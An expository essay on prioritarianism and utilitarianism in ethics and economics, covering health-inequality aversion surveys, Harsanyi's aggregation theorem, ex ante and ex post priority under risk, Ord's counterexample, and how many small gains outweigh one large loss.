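Health economists have tried to measure how much extra weight the public would give to the worse off, using years of healthy life as a stand-in for well-being. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, analysed the answers of 244 members of the public to an online survey. The poorest fifth of people in England could expect about 62 years in full health and the richest fifth about 74. Respondents chose seven times between two government programmes.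 Programme A always gave the richest fifth seven more years and the poorest fifth three. Programme B always gave the richest fifth three more years, while its benefit to the poorest fifth started at eight years and shrank with each question.

Someone who cares only about total health should prefer B when it gives the poorest eight years, be indifferent at seven, and prefer A below seven. Only 3 per cent of respondents answered this way. About 51 per cent gave the poorest extra weight but not absolute priority, and 16 per cent favoured the rich. Another 27 per cent would give up possible gains to the poorest to reduce inequality.

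The median respondent had a γ of 10.95. In Nagel's example, this would make a unit at level 10 worth about 3.9 million times as much as a unit at level 40. But the levels for the poorest and richest fifths, 62 and 74, are much closer in ratio. Since (74/62)^10.95 is about 7, the median respondent's answers imply that a small gain in health for the poorest fifth counts about seven times as much as the same gain for the richest.

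Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, asked 965 American adults nearly the same questions in 2023, with starting levels of 58 and 72 healthy years. The median γ was 9.1, which implies a weight of 7.2, very close to the English result. However, this figure covers only the 440 people whose answers fitted a consistent pattern, and few of them were near the median, as 132 chose programme A every time and 154 chose B every time. Some of these people may hold extreme views, but someone who wasn't paying attention would also give the same answer seven times. The survey company removed only the fastest 5 per cent of respondents.

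The figure of seven is less exact than it looks. In both countries the median respondent preferred one more year for the poorest fifth to four more for the richest, and switched to programme A only when B no longer gave the poorest anything extra. The researchers placed the point of indifference halfway between the two questions, where half a year for the poorest balances four years for the richest, and calculated the weight from that. But someone who gives the poorest absolute priority would have answered the same way, since leximin favours the programme that does more for the rich when the poorest gain equally from both. The American answers show only that the median weight is above 3.8, the weight of someone indifferent between one year for the poorest and four for the richest.

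Results from other surveys vary widely. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a systematic review, covers 15 British studies. Eight found aversion to health inequality, two found none and five had mixed results. The implied weights on the worse-off group start at 1, the utilitarian weight. The review gives a range for one study from 6.8 to infinity, which would be absolute priority, and a study by Paul Dolan and Aki Tsuchiya implies a weight of 166. Robson and colleagues suggest that Dolan and Tsuchiya's respondents, who were interviewed face to face, may have wanted to make a good impression.

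The wording of the questions seems to matter too. Five of the seven British studies that compared social classes found aversion to inequality, but only three of the eight that described the groups neutrally did. If people were giving priority to those with fewer healthy years, it shouldn't matter whether the groups are called rich and poor. The surveys may therefore partly measure a belief that health differences between classes are unfair, which is an egalitarian reason for favouring the poor. Many respondents were clearly not prioritarians. The Americans who always chose B preferred giving the poorest two more years and the richest three to giving the poorest three and the richest seven, which is worse for both groups. Parfit meant his Priority View to avoid this kind of levelling down.

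One chapter of *Prioritarianism in Practice* reviews surveys and laboratory experiments on people's impartial judgements about distribution in general. It finds no broad support for the Pigou-Dalton principle, the condition that separates prioritarians from utilitarians. Adler and Norheim reply, correctly, that a moral theory doesn't depend on popular acceptance. But the lack of support makes it harder to argue that heavy weights for the worse off are common sense.

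### Where the policies differ

Even weights that look moderate can change what a government ought to do. The chapter on income tax in *Prioritarianism in Practice* simulates the best tax rates for many populations, assuming that people may work less when taxes are higher. Replacing the utilitarian sum with a prioritarian one tends to change the best rates significantly, even when the priority is at the low end of the range the researchers consider. The chapter on primary schools also finds significant differences between the two approaches in how a school should divide its resources among pupils.

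The chapter on safety regulation challenges the idea that the two views rarely conflict. Suppose a regulator can reduce the risk of death by the same amount for either a rich person or a poor one. Utilitarians favour the rich person, because a year of life generally contains more well-being for someone with a higher income. Prioritarians give the poor person's gain more weight, and if the extra weight is large enough, they treat the two equally or favour the poor person. The usual argument that it is easier to help people who have little holds for money but not for years of life. Governments face this kind of choice whenever they regulate pollution, food or transport. Prioritarians also favour reducing risks to the young more strongly than utilitarians do, because people who die young have had less well-being over their lives.

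Giving priority to the worse off can also lead to policies that its supporters may not expect. If economies keep growing, people today will be worse off than people in the future. The more weight prioritarians give to the worse off, the less they will then ask people today to sacrifice to prevent damage from climate change. This lowers the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by a tonne of emissions expressed as a loss to people today. Discounting, the common practice of giving less weight to benefits the later they arrive, also lowers it. A possible climate catastrophe complicates this, because it could make future people worse off than people today.

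In some cases the two views disagree but little is at stake. Robson and colleagues apply their results to two ways of encouraging people in England to get screened for bowel cancer. A reminder sent to everyone would add 4,000 years of healthy life per 100,000 people, while a reminder aimed at the poorest areas would add 3,850. Prioritarians should choose the targeted reminder if their γ is above 8, as the median English respondent's was. They would give up 150 of the 4,000 years, less than 4 per cent.

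Giving priority to the worst off is less likely to change a donor's choice among charities for the very poor. If one charity does a hundred times as much good as another, a prioritarian with a γ of 2 would choose the less effective one only if its recipients had less than a tenth of the well-being of the other charity's recipients, which is unlikely if both groups are very poor. The same prioritarian might disagree strongly with a utilitarian about how a rich country should spend its health budget. So the claim that priority makes little practical difference is more plausible for the typical effective altruist's donations than for public policy.

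Health authorities do not treat the extra weight as negligible. In 2014 a group advising the World Health Organization recommended giving priority to the worse off as a separate criterion, alongside cost-effectiveness and protection against financial risk. Norway and the Netherlands consider how ill patients would be without a treatment when deciding whether to pay for it.

### Broome's argument that nothing has changed

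Broome, who doubts that people can measure well-being independently of g, has questioned whether prioritarians differ from utilitarians at all. Someone could define a new measure of well-being, w*, equal to g(w). The prioritarian's sum of g(w) is then the sum of w*, so the prioritarian seems to be a utilitarian who measures well-being differently.

If g is the square root, for example, levels of 4, 9, 16 and 25 become 2, 3, 4 and 5. On the old measure, a person who goes from 16 to 25 gains nine units, and a person who goes from 4 to 9 gains five. A prioritarian who uses the square root says the second gain is smaller but matters just as much. A utilitarian who uses the new measure says both people gain one unit. The two always agree about which outcome is better.

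Adler replies, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he wrote with Holtug, that the two measures give different amounts for how much people gain, so they can't both be right. A measure of well-being should come from a theory of what makes a life go well, and philosophers should not adjust it to fit a moral ranking they already hold. Given such a measure, utilitarians and prioritarians will rank some outcomes differently.

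Adler's reply is correct within its limits, but it assumes that people can know the size of a benefit without first deciding how much it should count. This is easiest to believe for a hedonist like Tännsjö, who thinks that well-being is happiness and that happiness is a feeling with a certain intensity. It is harder to believe if well-being also includes friendship or achievement, because it is then unclear what could show that one gain is exactly twice as large as another, apart from a judgement about how much each gain matters. Economists often infer the size of benefits from choices between gambles, but that method works only if people's caution about risk reflects the size of the benefits.

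The two readings are easily confused. Atkinson originally applied his function to income, and with a γ of 1 the score is the sum of the logarithms of people's incomes. A utilitarian who believes that well-being rises with the logarithm of income would use this formula, and so would a prioritarian who believes that income measures well-being directly and that gains to the worse off matter more. The survey results are open to the same doubt, because respondents judged years of healthy life rather than well-being. Someone who gives seven times as much weight to a healthy year for the poorest fifth might think that the year benefits its recipient seven times as much, and a utilitarian could agree.

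Some utilitarians openly accept the relabelled view, which *Near Utilitarian Alternatives* calls "diminishing basic goods utilitarianism". On this view, an extra minute of happiness benefits people more if they have been suffering than if they were already fairly happy, even though the happiness feels the same. The chapter suggests that it leads to the same practical verdicts as prioritarianism while avoiding some of prioritarianism's theoretical problems.

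Some people say they are not utilitarians only because they think the worst off deserve extra weight. They are right only if the extra weight applies to well-being itself and they have some idea of what a unit of well-being is apart from how much it matters morally.

The difference between prioritarianism and the relabelled view matters most when a choice affects only one person. Tännsjö describes a patient who will die without treatment, but who could live for another year with good days and sessions of painful therapy. Suppose the year contains 300 good days worth one unit each, 20 days of therapy worth minus ten each, and otherwise neutral days. The total is 100, so the year is good for the patient. Tännsjö thinks the best version of prioritarianism gives extra weight to people who are badly off at the time, because its point is to take suffering seriously. If suffering counts double,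 the weighted total is 300 − 400, or −100. The prioritarian must then say that saving the patient makes the outcome worse, even though it is better for the patient and affects nobody else. On the relabelled view, the year is worth −100 to the patient, so treatment would be a mistake on ordinary prudential grounds. Both conclusions are hard to accept, but if they are wrong, the first is a moral mistake and the second is a mistake about what is good for the patient.

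Tännsjö sees this case as a strong reason to reject prioritarianism, but he concedes that he has "no knock-down argument" against people who think the bad days outweigh the good ones. Prioritarians who apply the weights to whole lives avoid the objection, because the treatment adds 100 units to the patient's life. Since g is increasing, more well-being over a whole life always raises the score.

In *Prioritarianism in Health-Care*, Reichlin (2021) agrees with Tännsjö that priority should go to those who are badly off now, but he thinks it applies only when the interests of different people conflict. Patients may balance the good and bad days of their own lives as they like. He considers prioritarianism closer to egalitarianism than to utilitarianism because it aims to help those in the most urgent need rather than maximise a weighted total. He also holds that small benefits to many better-off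 people should not outweigh a significant benefit to one badly off person. This view is more than a small amendment to utilitarianism. It also differs from the standard prioritarian formula, which ranks every pair of outcomes, including those that differ for only one person, and always adds benefits up.

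## What happens to priority weighting when outcomes are uncertain

Nagel's parent knows exactly how each child would fare in the city and in the suburb. Donors, doctors and governments seldom know that much, because a vaccine can have side effects and a grant can fail. This kind of uncertainty, about outcomes rather than moral theories, makes it much harder to describe prioritarianism as a small amendment to utilitarianism. A theorem derives the plain sum of well-being from a few modest-looking assumptions about chance, so anyone who uses another formula has to reject at least one of them.

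### Harsanyi's theorem

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Mill, Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but assumed that one should add up well-being. In their view, the economist John Harsanyi gave the first compelling arguments for adding up well-being. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem about prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

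Some rankings of prospects follow expected utility. In such a ranking, each outcome has a number, called its utility, and one prospect ranks above another if its average utility, weighted by probability, is higher. These numbers need not measure happiness or anything else. *Measure of Morality* (2025) explains that the ranking fixes them except for the zero and the size of the unit, which are as arbitrary as on a thermometer.

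The theorem has three premises:

1. For each person i, there is a utility function uᵢ that ranks prospects by how good they are for that person.
2. There is a utility function V that ranks prospects by how good they are morally.
3. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good morally. If one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is morally better.

The last of these is ex ante Pareto, where "ex ante" means before anyone knows how things turn out. Together the premises imply that, for every outcome x,

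V(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b,

where the weights a₁ to aₙ are fixed positive numbers and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

Two people and a few coin tosses are enough to show why. Write V(1, 0) for the moral value of an outcome in which Ann has a utility of 1 and Ben has 0. One toss leads to (1, 0) on heads and (0, 1) on tails. Another leads to (1, 1) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. Each person has an even chance of getting 1 in both tosses, so by ex ante Pareto the tosses are equally good. Since the moral value of a toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes,

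V(1, 0) + V(0, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(0, 0).

Rearranging this gives V(1, 1) − V(0, 1) = V(1, 0) − V(0, 0). Raising Ann from 0 to 1 therefore adds the same moral value whether Ben is at 1 or at 0, so the gap between them can't matter.

Now suppose that Ben has 1 whatever happens, and we can either give Ann 1 for certain or toss a coin to decide whether she gets 2 or 0. The two options are equally good for her and make no difference to Ben, so they are equally good morally, and V(1, 1) is halfway between V(0, 1) and V(2, 1). Raising Ann from 0 to 1 therefore adds exactly as much as raising her from 1 to 2, so her level can't matter either, which excludes extra weight for the worse off. If each unit for Ann adds a constant amount whatever their levels, and the same goes for Ben, then V is a weighted sum. The general proof extends this reasoning to any number of people and any probabilities.

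The weights could still differ between people. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a post by an effective altruist, compares this to an election in which "everyone gets a vote, but some people's votes count more than others". Impartiality makes the weights equal if everyone's utility is on a common scale. Harsanyi didn't think he needed to assume impartiality separately, because he had another argument for equal weights. He held that people make a moral judgement when they rank outcomes as if they had an equal chance of being in anyone's place. With n people, each place has probability 1/n, so the value of an outcome is the average of everyone's utilities.

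Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, thought this second argument did little to support utilitarianism because its premises are too close to its conclusion. Suppose someone imposes a great burden on one person to give small benefits to many people who are much better off. It would be a poor answer to the victim's complaint to say that he could rationally have accepted the arrangement if he hadn't known who he was. The theorem is harder to dismiss, since it doesn't depend on anybody imagining being someone else.

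### The Bernoulli premise

The theorem is about the sum of utilities, but utilitarians want to add up well-being, so they need a further premise to connect the two. Philosophers call this premise Bernoulli, after an eighteenth-century mathematician. It holds that one prospect is better for a person than another if and only if it gives that person more expected well-being. For example, a guaranteed well-being of 50 is as good for Ann as an even chance of 60 or 40. If Bernoulli is true, a person's level of well-being can serve as their utility, and the theorem yields the utilitarian ranking.

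According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), the economist Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that the result concerns utilitarianism proper. Sen and the economist John Weymark reject the step from utility to well-being because the numbers that describe someone's ranking of gambles might not measure how well that person's life goes. Most philosophers who write about risk and priority have nonetheless assumed Bernoulli's hypothesis, that these numbers do measure well-being, and the clashes below depend on it.

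### Ann and Ben toss a coin

Someone can either toss a coin for Ann and Ben, or give both of them a level of 46 for certain.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, with the toss | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Ben, with the toss | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Either of them, without the toss | 46 | 46 | 46 |

Suppose a fair coin toss will leave either Ann or Ben with a well-being of 80 and the other with 20, while the alternative gives each of them 46 for certain. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of people's well-being scores either result of the toss at √80 + √20 ≈ 13.42 and the certain option at 2√46 ≈ 13.56, and so prefers the certain option. But Ann and Ben each have an expected well-being of 50 from the toss, four units more than the certain option gives them. The prioritarian's preference therefore violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option is better if it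 gives everyone higher expected well-being.

The prioritarian in this example applies the weights to the levels of well-being people end up with. The resulting view, ex post prioritarianism, scores a prospect by multiplying the prioritarian score of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results. It satisfies Harsanyi's assumption that the moral ranking follows expected utility, so by his theorem it must violate ex ante Pareto in some cases.

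How badly priority weighting violates the Pareto principle depends on how steep the weights are. With the square root, a sure 45 each is exactly as good as the toss, so avoiding the inequality can justify losing up to five units of each person's expected well-being. The square root corresponds to a γ of 0.5 in the Atkinson family. The sure amount that matches the toss is 49 with a γ of 0.1, 40 with a γ of 1, and 32 with a γ of 2. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves a general result, that rankings that come close to satisfying the Pareto principle also come close to being weighted sums. Mild priority therefore requires only small losses in expected well-being, but anyone who wants the weights to make a large difference must be willing to make everyone's prospects considerably worse in some cases.

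A prioritarian can avoid violating ex ante Pareto by applying the weighting function g to each person's expected well-being instead, a view called ex ante prioritarianism. Ann and Ben each have an expected 50 from the toss, so the toss scores 2 × √50 = 14.14, more than the 13.56 for a certain 46 each.

Ex ante prioritarians know before the toss that it will leave one person at 80 and the other at 20, which they consider worse than 46 each. By tossing the coin, they pick an option that is certain to have the worse result. This violates what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls State Dominance, the condition that a prospect is better if its outcome is better however things turn out. Ex ante prioritarians also have trouble sticking to their decisions. If the coin lands heads and they can still give both people 46, nothing is uncertain any longer, so they compare the weighted totals,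 13.42 for 80 and 20 against 13.56 for 46 each, and switch. Ann and Ben are then certain to get 46 each, although sticking to the toss would have given both a better prospect.

There is, however, a case for considering people's chances. If Ann and Ben are equally sick and only one can have a medicine, many people think it fairer to toss a coin than to give it to Ann. The outcomes are equally good whoever gets it, so neither a utilitarian nor an ex post prioritarian can see the toss as an improvement. An ex ante prioritarian can. If the person who gets the medicine ends up at 80 and the other at 20, the toss gives each an expected 50 and scores 14.14, while giving the medicine to Ann scores 13.42. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection to Harsanyi in 1967, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists Diamond's paper among the early discussions of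 the theorem and fair distribution. Ex ante weights are harder to apply when a choice affects who will exist because, as Gustafsson notes, calculating expectations for people who may never exist requires comparing existence with non-existence.

Some prioritarians use a third formula. For each possible outcome, they find the level of wellbeing that would be just as good if everyone had it, as in the decomposition theorem. They then average these levels, weighted by probability. The table shows which conditions each formula satisfies if Bernoulli is true.

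| Way of ranking prospects | State Dominance | Ex ante Pareto | Unaffected people make no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum of well-being (utilitarian) | yes | yes | yes |
| Ex post prioritarianism | yes | no | yes |
| Ex ante prioritarianism | no | yes | yes |
| Expected equal level | yes | no | no |

Utilitarians satisfy every condition in the table, but prioritarians can reply that utilitarians do so only by ignoring the Pigou-Dalton principle. The coin toss shows that any ranking that satisfies this principle must violate State Dominance or ex ante Pareto, so egalitarians and supporters of leximin face the same choice as prioritarians.

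### One patient or two

Ann and Ben's interests conflict once the coin lands. In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) used cases with only one person, where questions of fairness between people don't arise. Suppose Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and a doctor has to treat her before anyone knows which.

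| | If the impairment is severe | If it is slight | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Treatment B | 2 | 10 | 6 |

If Bernoulli's hypothesis is true, B is better for Anandi. But a prioritarian doctor who scores outcomes by the square root of well-being gives A an ex post score of 2.323 and B a score of 2.288, and so chooses A. If Anandi asks why she got the treatment with the worse prospects, the doctor can't point to anyone else who needed help more.

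Now suppose that two patients have one impairment each. Treatment A raises the severely impaired patient from 2 to 4, and treatment B raises the slightly impaired one from 7 to 10. Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree that there is a strong reason to choose A, because the patient who loses out under B is a different person from the one who gains. An ex post prioritarian gives A a score of 4.646 and B a score of 4.576. These are exactly twice the scores in Anandi's case, so on this view it makes no difference whether the possible losses and gains belong to one life or two. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this fails to take the separateness of persons seriously. In their view, a utilitarian makes the opposite mistake by choosing B in both cases.

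Otsuka gives a family version of this pair of cases in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, changing Nagel's story so that the children are thirteen-year-old twins, one of whom will soon be severely disabled. Otsuka then imagines a parent whose only child is equally likely to become disabled or stay healthy. This child would gain slightly more from moving to the suburb if healthy than from moving to the city if disabled. Otsuka thinks that the parent of the only child may choose the suburb, even if the parent of the twins ought to choose the city.

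Andrew Williams replied that prioritarianism is a principle for resolving conflicts between people, so it doesn't apply to Anandi, and the doctor may give her B. Reichlin limits priority in the same way. *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?* (Lange 2016) compares this kind of restricted prioritarianism with a rival theory, and notes that both require a distribution to be justifiable to each person in terms of the strength of that person's own claim. The restriction is hard to extend to cases with both risk and conflict. If the weights apply as soon as anyone else's interests are involved, then a stranger who would gain a thousandth of a unit from A could change which treatment Anandi should get. If instead each person's claim depends on his or her expected well-being, and weights apply only between claims, the view becomes ex ante prioritarianism, which violates State Dominance.

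Parfit accepted the conclusion about single people and tried to show that it isn't strange. In one of his cases, Tom and Ted are strangers. One is very badly off and the other very well off, and each is equally likely to be either. Act X would raise the badly off man from 10 to 20, and act Y would raise the well off man from 80 to 91. Each man expects 50 if we do X and 50.5 if we do Y. Parfit thought we should do X, and so did Otsuka. In another case, Tom is the only person affected, and he is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80. From Tom's point of view nothing has changed. If he turns out to be badly off after we do Y, he can complain that we should have done X because he needed it more. We could reply that Y gave him the better prospect, but that was also true when Ted was involved, and Otsuka agrees that it didn't answer the complaint then.

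Parfit's argument shows how hard it is to explain the difference between the one-person and two-person cases in terms of any one person's complaint. But someone who shares Otsuka and Voorhoeve's judgement can answer that Tom's complaint in the case with Ted is partly about Ted, because Y would have made Ted even better off while leaving Tom the worse off of the two. When Tom is alone, nobody else would gain from Y.

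Parfit also proposed a hybrid view, on which final levels and expected levels both matter and low levels of either kind get extra weight. This view gives a weaker reason to choose the city for the only child than for the twins, the shift that Otsuka and Voorhoeve said prioritarians couldn't explain. Otsuka's article is partly a reply to this proposal. In it, he has to defend the stronger claim that we may give no extra weight at all to the bad outcome when only one person's possible lives are at stake.

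To make sure that his argument doesn't depend on a parent's special duties, Otsuka replaces the parent with an aunt who has to decide quickly where her firm will send her teenage nephew's step-parent, with no time to ask the boy what he wants. Otsuka argues that she may choose what an ideally rational person in the boy's position would prefer for his own sake, and that this is the option with the highest expected utility. That is persuasive if, as Otsuka holds, ideally rational preferences between gambles also measure how large a benefit is. A prioritarian who measures benefits in some other way needn't agree that the boy should always prefer the higher expected well-being.

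Holtug offers two further replies. In the first, a child called Friedrich might have a bad life or a good one, and would get the same benefit of five units in either. Holtug finds it morally more urgent that Friedrich gets the benefit if his life is bad, even though no second child is involved. The second reply is that the value of a choice depends on what actually happens. If Anandi develops the severe impairment, treatment A is both better for her and morally better, and if she develops the slight one, B is. The morally better treatment is therefore always the one that is better for her, but the doctor can't know which impairment is coming, so this view gives no direct guidance. The doctor needs a further procedure for deciding under uncertainty, and if that procedure is to maximise expected prioritarian value, Anandi gets treatment A after all.

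David O'Brien's new article in *Utilitas*, introduced in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could* (2026) from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, returns to a case of Otsuka's in which only one of two possible people will ever exist. Ann would be badly off and Bob would be well off, and we have to choose now between a smaller benefit for Ann if she exists and a larger one for Bob if he does. Because they will never both exist, there will be no inequality between them. Nor can we tell Ann that she had a chance of the larger benefit, since she would not have existed to receive it. Someone who still favours Ann has a reason that an egalitarian who compares only actual people can't easily explain.

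### Ord's counterexample

Many people became prioritarians because they liked equal distributions but disliked levelling down. Ord (2015) directs *A New Counterexample to Prioritarianism* at them. He asks whether two people should take a fair coin toss that leaves both with a wellbeing of 4 on heads and 100 on tails, or a guaranteed 36 for one and 49 for the other.

Suppose a fair coin toss would leave two people with either 4 units of well-being each or 100 each, while a certain option would give one 36 and the other 49. The toss keeps them equal and gives each an expected 52. But if we weight well-being by its square root, the toss has an expected ex post score of 12, the average of 4 and 20, while the certain option scores 6 + 7 = 13. The ex post prioritarian therefore chooses the certain option, even though it is less equal and gives both people worse prospects.

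The numbers suit the square root function, but Ord gives a method that works for any concave function. He starts with a low level a and a high level d, then sets two levels between them, one just under a third of the way up and the other just under two thirds. The certain option gives one person each of these two levels, while the coin toss gives both people a or both people d. If the function is nearly a straight line, the two levels must be very close to one third and two thirds, so mild prioritarians make only a slight mistake.

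Ord's case works because the same curved function makes prioritarians averse to both inequality and risk. Adler and Holtug reply that prioritarians don't care about inequality as such, so Ord's case should worry them no more than any other violation of ex ante Pareto. They are right about prioritarians' official reasons, but their reply does little to reassure someone who became a prioritarian to explain why the gap between Ann and Ben looked wrong.

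The formula that averages equal levels avoids Ord's counterexample. The toss leaves everyone equal, so its score is the average of 4 and 100, or 52. The pair at 36 and 49 scores lower, because it is as good as both people being at 42.25. The formula also gives the same answer as Anandi about her own case, if she is the only person. But it makes unaffected people relevant again. Suppose the only other person is an ancient Egyptian whose level nobody can change. With the square root, Anandi's doctor should choose B if the Egyptian's level was below about 52, and A if it was above. Parfit's Egyptology objection therefore applies to this version of prioritarianism, although the view was supposed to avoid it.

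### What the units are

All these cases assume that we know what a unit of well-being is. McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, thinks that prioritarians have used two different measures without noticing. One, which he calls the natural measure, is based on comparing differences in how well lives go, without considering chance. The other is based on gambles. It assigns numbers so that a sure 50 is as good for a person as an even chance of 60 or 40, which makes Bernoulli true by definition. McCarthy observes that Parfit used the natural measure in 1991 and the gamble measure in 2012.

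He sees no guarantee that the two measures agree, and experiments on preferences suggest that they don't. If they differ, the same ranking of outcomes can be prioritarian by the natural measure and utilitarian by the gamble measure. This is Broome's rescaling argument again, except that the second scale now has an independent basis in people's rational attitudes to risk.

McCarthy concludes that intuitions for the Pigou-Dalton principle are unreliable. If the principle means something different on each measure, and people accept it without noticing which measure they are using, it is hard to believe that they see its truth directly. The gamble measure depends on axioms and mathematics too complicated for anyone to have direct intuitions about its units.

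McCarthy prefers to define prioritarianism without any units. In a population where everyone is equally well off, a gamble might be exactly as good for each person as a certain middling life. On his definition, prioritarians think the certain life is morally better. This makes the view a kind of moral caution on people's behalf that goes beyond what their own interests call for, even when nobody is worse off than anyone else. McCarthy argues that the view is false for ethical and conceptual reasons. If his definition is right, the most natural argument for priority, that the needs of the badly off matter more, supports a different view.

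Hilary Greaves's *Antiprioritarianism* (2015) distinguishes Primitivist prioritarianism, which weights quantities of well-being that it takes as basic, from Technical prioritarianism, which weights utilities derived from gambles. Many prioritarians have moved to the technical version because it is hard to say what the basic quantities are. Greaves argues that the two are entirely distinct theories, and that the intuition in favour of the worse off does not support the technical one.

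Her argument does not refute the Primitivist version, provided that quantities of well-being make sense without reference to risk. A Primitivist can also reject Bernoulli, because the definition of well-being does not make it true.

### What a non-utilitarian has to give up

A person who accepts impartiality and welfarism but rejects the plain sum must therefore reject ex ante Pareto, the claim that the moral ranking follows expected utility, or the claim that a prospect is as good for a person as their expected well-being under it. One way to reject the last claim is to deny that the value of prospects for a single person follows expected utility of any kind.

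Denying Bernoulli seems the least objectionable option. Suppose it is reasonable for people to be cautious about their own lives, so that a loss of 30 units counts for more than an equally likely gain of 30. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, the toss between 80 and 20 is only as good for Ann as a sure 45. The sure 46 is then better for both Ann and Ben, and the prioritarian who chooses it satisfies ex ante Pareto. The utilitarian still prefers the toss, because it gives a total of 100 rather than 92, and so makes everyone's prospects worse. Under this assumption, Harsanyi's theorem becomes an argument for prioritarianism.

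On this approach, priority for the worse off can't be any steeper than the caution people should show about their own risks. If prudence follows the square root but the moral weights follow the logarithm, the conflict returns, because a sure 42 each would be morally better than the toss but worse for both people. Weights steep enough to favour moving Nagel's family to the city require a γ of about 2. On that scale, a prudent person would rather have a sure level of 20 than an even chance of 10 or any higher level, even a million. Few people are that cautious, so this approach supports mild priority much better than heavy priority. It also bases the reason for favouring the worse off on how people should treat risks to themselves, which isn't what most prioritarians had in mind.

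Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory replaces expected utility with an approach that lets people give bad possibilities more weight than their probabilities warrant, as long as they do so consistently. One simple rule is to start with the worst possible level and add each further gain multiplied by the square of the chance of getting it. An even chance of 20 or 80 is then worth 20 + ¼ × 60 = 35. Buchak combines this with Harsanyi's idea of judging an outcome as if one had an equal chance of being anyone in it. For Ann, Ben and Cal, the squaring rule gives weights of 5, 3 and 1 to the worst off, the middle person and the best off.

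These weights depend on how people rank relative to one another, so the result isn't prioritarianism. Buchak accepts this in *Relative priority* (2022), and holds that the good of the relatively worse off counts for more although inequality itself isn't bad. Her theory explains favouring the worse off by a rational attitude to risk, without transforming well-being. It also makes how well off ancient Egyptians were relevant to present choices, and anyone who finds that absurd will think she has given up too much.

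Rejecting expected utility is also a less effective way to avoid summing across people than it seems. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives the expected-utility form of the moral ranking from statewise dominance and some other axioms. It derives the additive form from a weak condition on prospects for people who are certain to exist, under which a prospect is better for someone if it gives them a better chance of reaching any given level of welfare. But ex post prioritarians satisfy this condition too, because they always count a better chance of a higher level as an improvement. The condition therefore supports summing across people but leaves open whether to transform their welfare levels first.

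Parfit rejected ex ante Pareto. He thought the principle seems compelling because people confuse it with another one, that we ought never to do what would actually be worse for everyone. Ex post prioritarians never violate this second principle. In the case of Tom and Ted, we know that whoever turns out to be badly off will be worse off if we do Y, even though Y gives both men better prospects. Parfit added that ex ante Pareto assumes that only people's self-interested reasons matter, and so is biased towards utilitarian conclusions.

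The principle also needs qualification when people disagree about the probabilities. Suppose Ann is 90 per cent sure that a horse will win and Ben is 90 per cent sure that it will lose. They can bet 10 units of well-being, and arranging the bet uses up one unit from each of them. Both expect to gain seven units, but their total will certainly fall by two. A utilitarian who judges by outcomes will want to stop the bet, although both prefer it. Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that judging by people's prospects and judging by outcomes are compatible when the probabilities are known, but not when they are uncertain. This weakens any defence of ex ante Pareto as simple respect for what people want. The disagreement argument doesn't help with Ann and Ben's coin, where everyone agrees on the odds.

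The clash also arises outside coin tosses. Suppose that each of 1,000 villagers has a level of 50, and a drug would independently give each one a 90 per cent chance of rising to 56 and a 10 per cent chance of falling to 9. Each villager's expected level with the drug is 51.3. A prioritarian who scores each life by the square root of its level would refuse to provide the drug, because the average score would fall from 7.07 to 7.03. If Bernoulli's hypothesis is true, the refusal is worse for every villager in advance. But the drug would almost certainly leave about 100 people with dreadful lives so that the others could gain six units each, and a prioritarian can cite this as a reason to refuse.

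If the villagers are able to choose, their choice may settle the matter. Otsuka distinguishes what it would be rational for someone to prefer from what they actually prefer, and notes that we often have reasons of autonomy to respect actual preferences. A prioritarian can accept such reasons and let each villager decide whether to take the drug. The hard cases for prioritarians are those in which someone must choose for strangers without being able to ask them, as donors to distant charities often do.

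## Whether priority weighting still adds up benefits across people

Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, but they still add up the weighted benefits across people. The prioritarian who refuses to give the villagers the drug when it harms 10 per cent of those who take it would provide it if it harmed 9 per cent, because the average score would then rise from 7.07 to 7.08. The drug would still leave about 90 of the 1,000 villagers with dreadful lives. Many people who say they are not utilitarians object to this kind of sum, as Hoel does with his hiccups and shark examples.

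### One large loss against many small gains

Suppose one person will fall from a level of 4 to a level of 1 unless we step in, but if we do, some people at level 100 will each miss a gain of 0.2. A utilitarian compares the loss of three units with the total gains. Fifteen people would gain three units in total, which is a tie, so with 16 or more the utilitarian lets the one person fall.

A prioritarian who uses the square root counts the fall as √4 − √1, or 1, and each gain as √100.2 − √100, or 0.009995. A hundred such gains add up to slightly less than 1, but 101 exceed it, so if at least 101 people gain, the prioritarian lets the person fall too.

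The same thing happens with every transformation function g. The many win as soon as their number is greater than

(g(4) − g(1)) / (g(100.2) − g(100)).

Because g is strictly increasing, the denominator of this fraction may be very small but is always above zero. The fraction is therefore finite, and a large enough crowd exceeds it. The numbers below use Atkinson's functions.

| γ | People needed to outweigh the one person's fall |
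|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 16 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 101 |
| 1 | 694 |
| 2 | 37,576 |
| 5 | about 12.5 billion |

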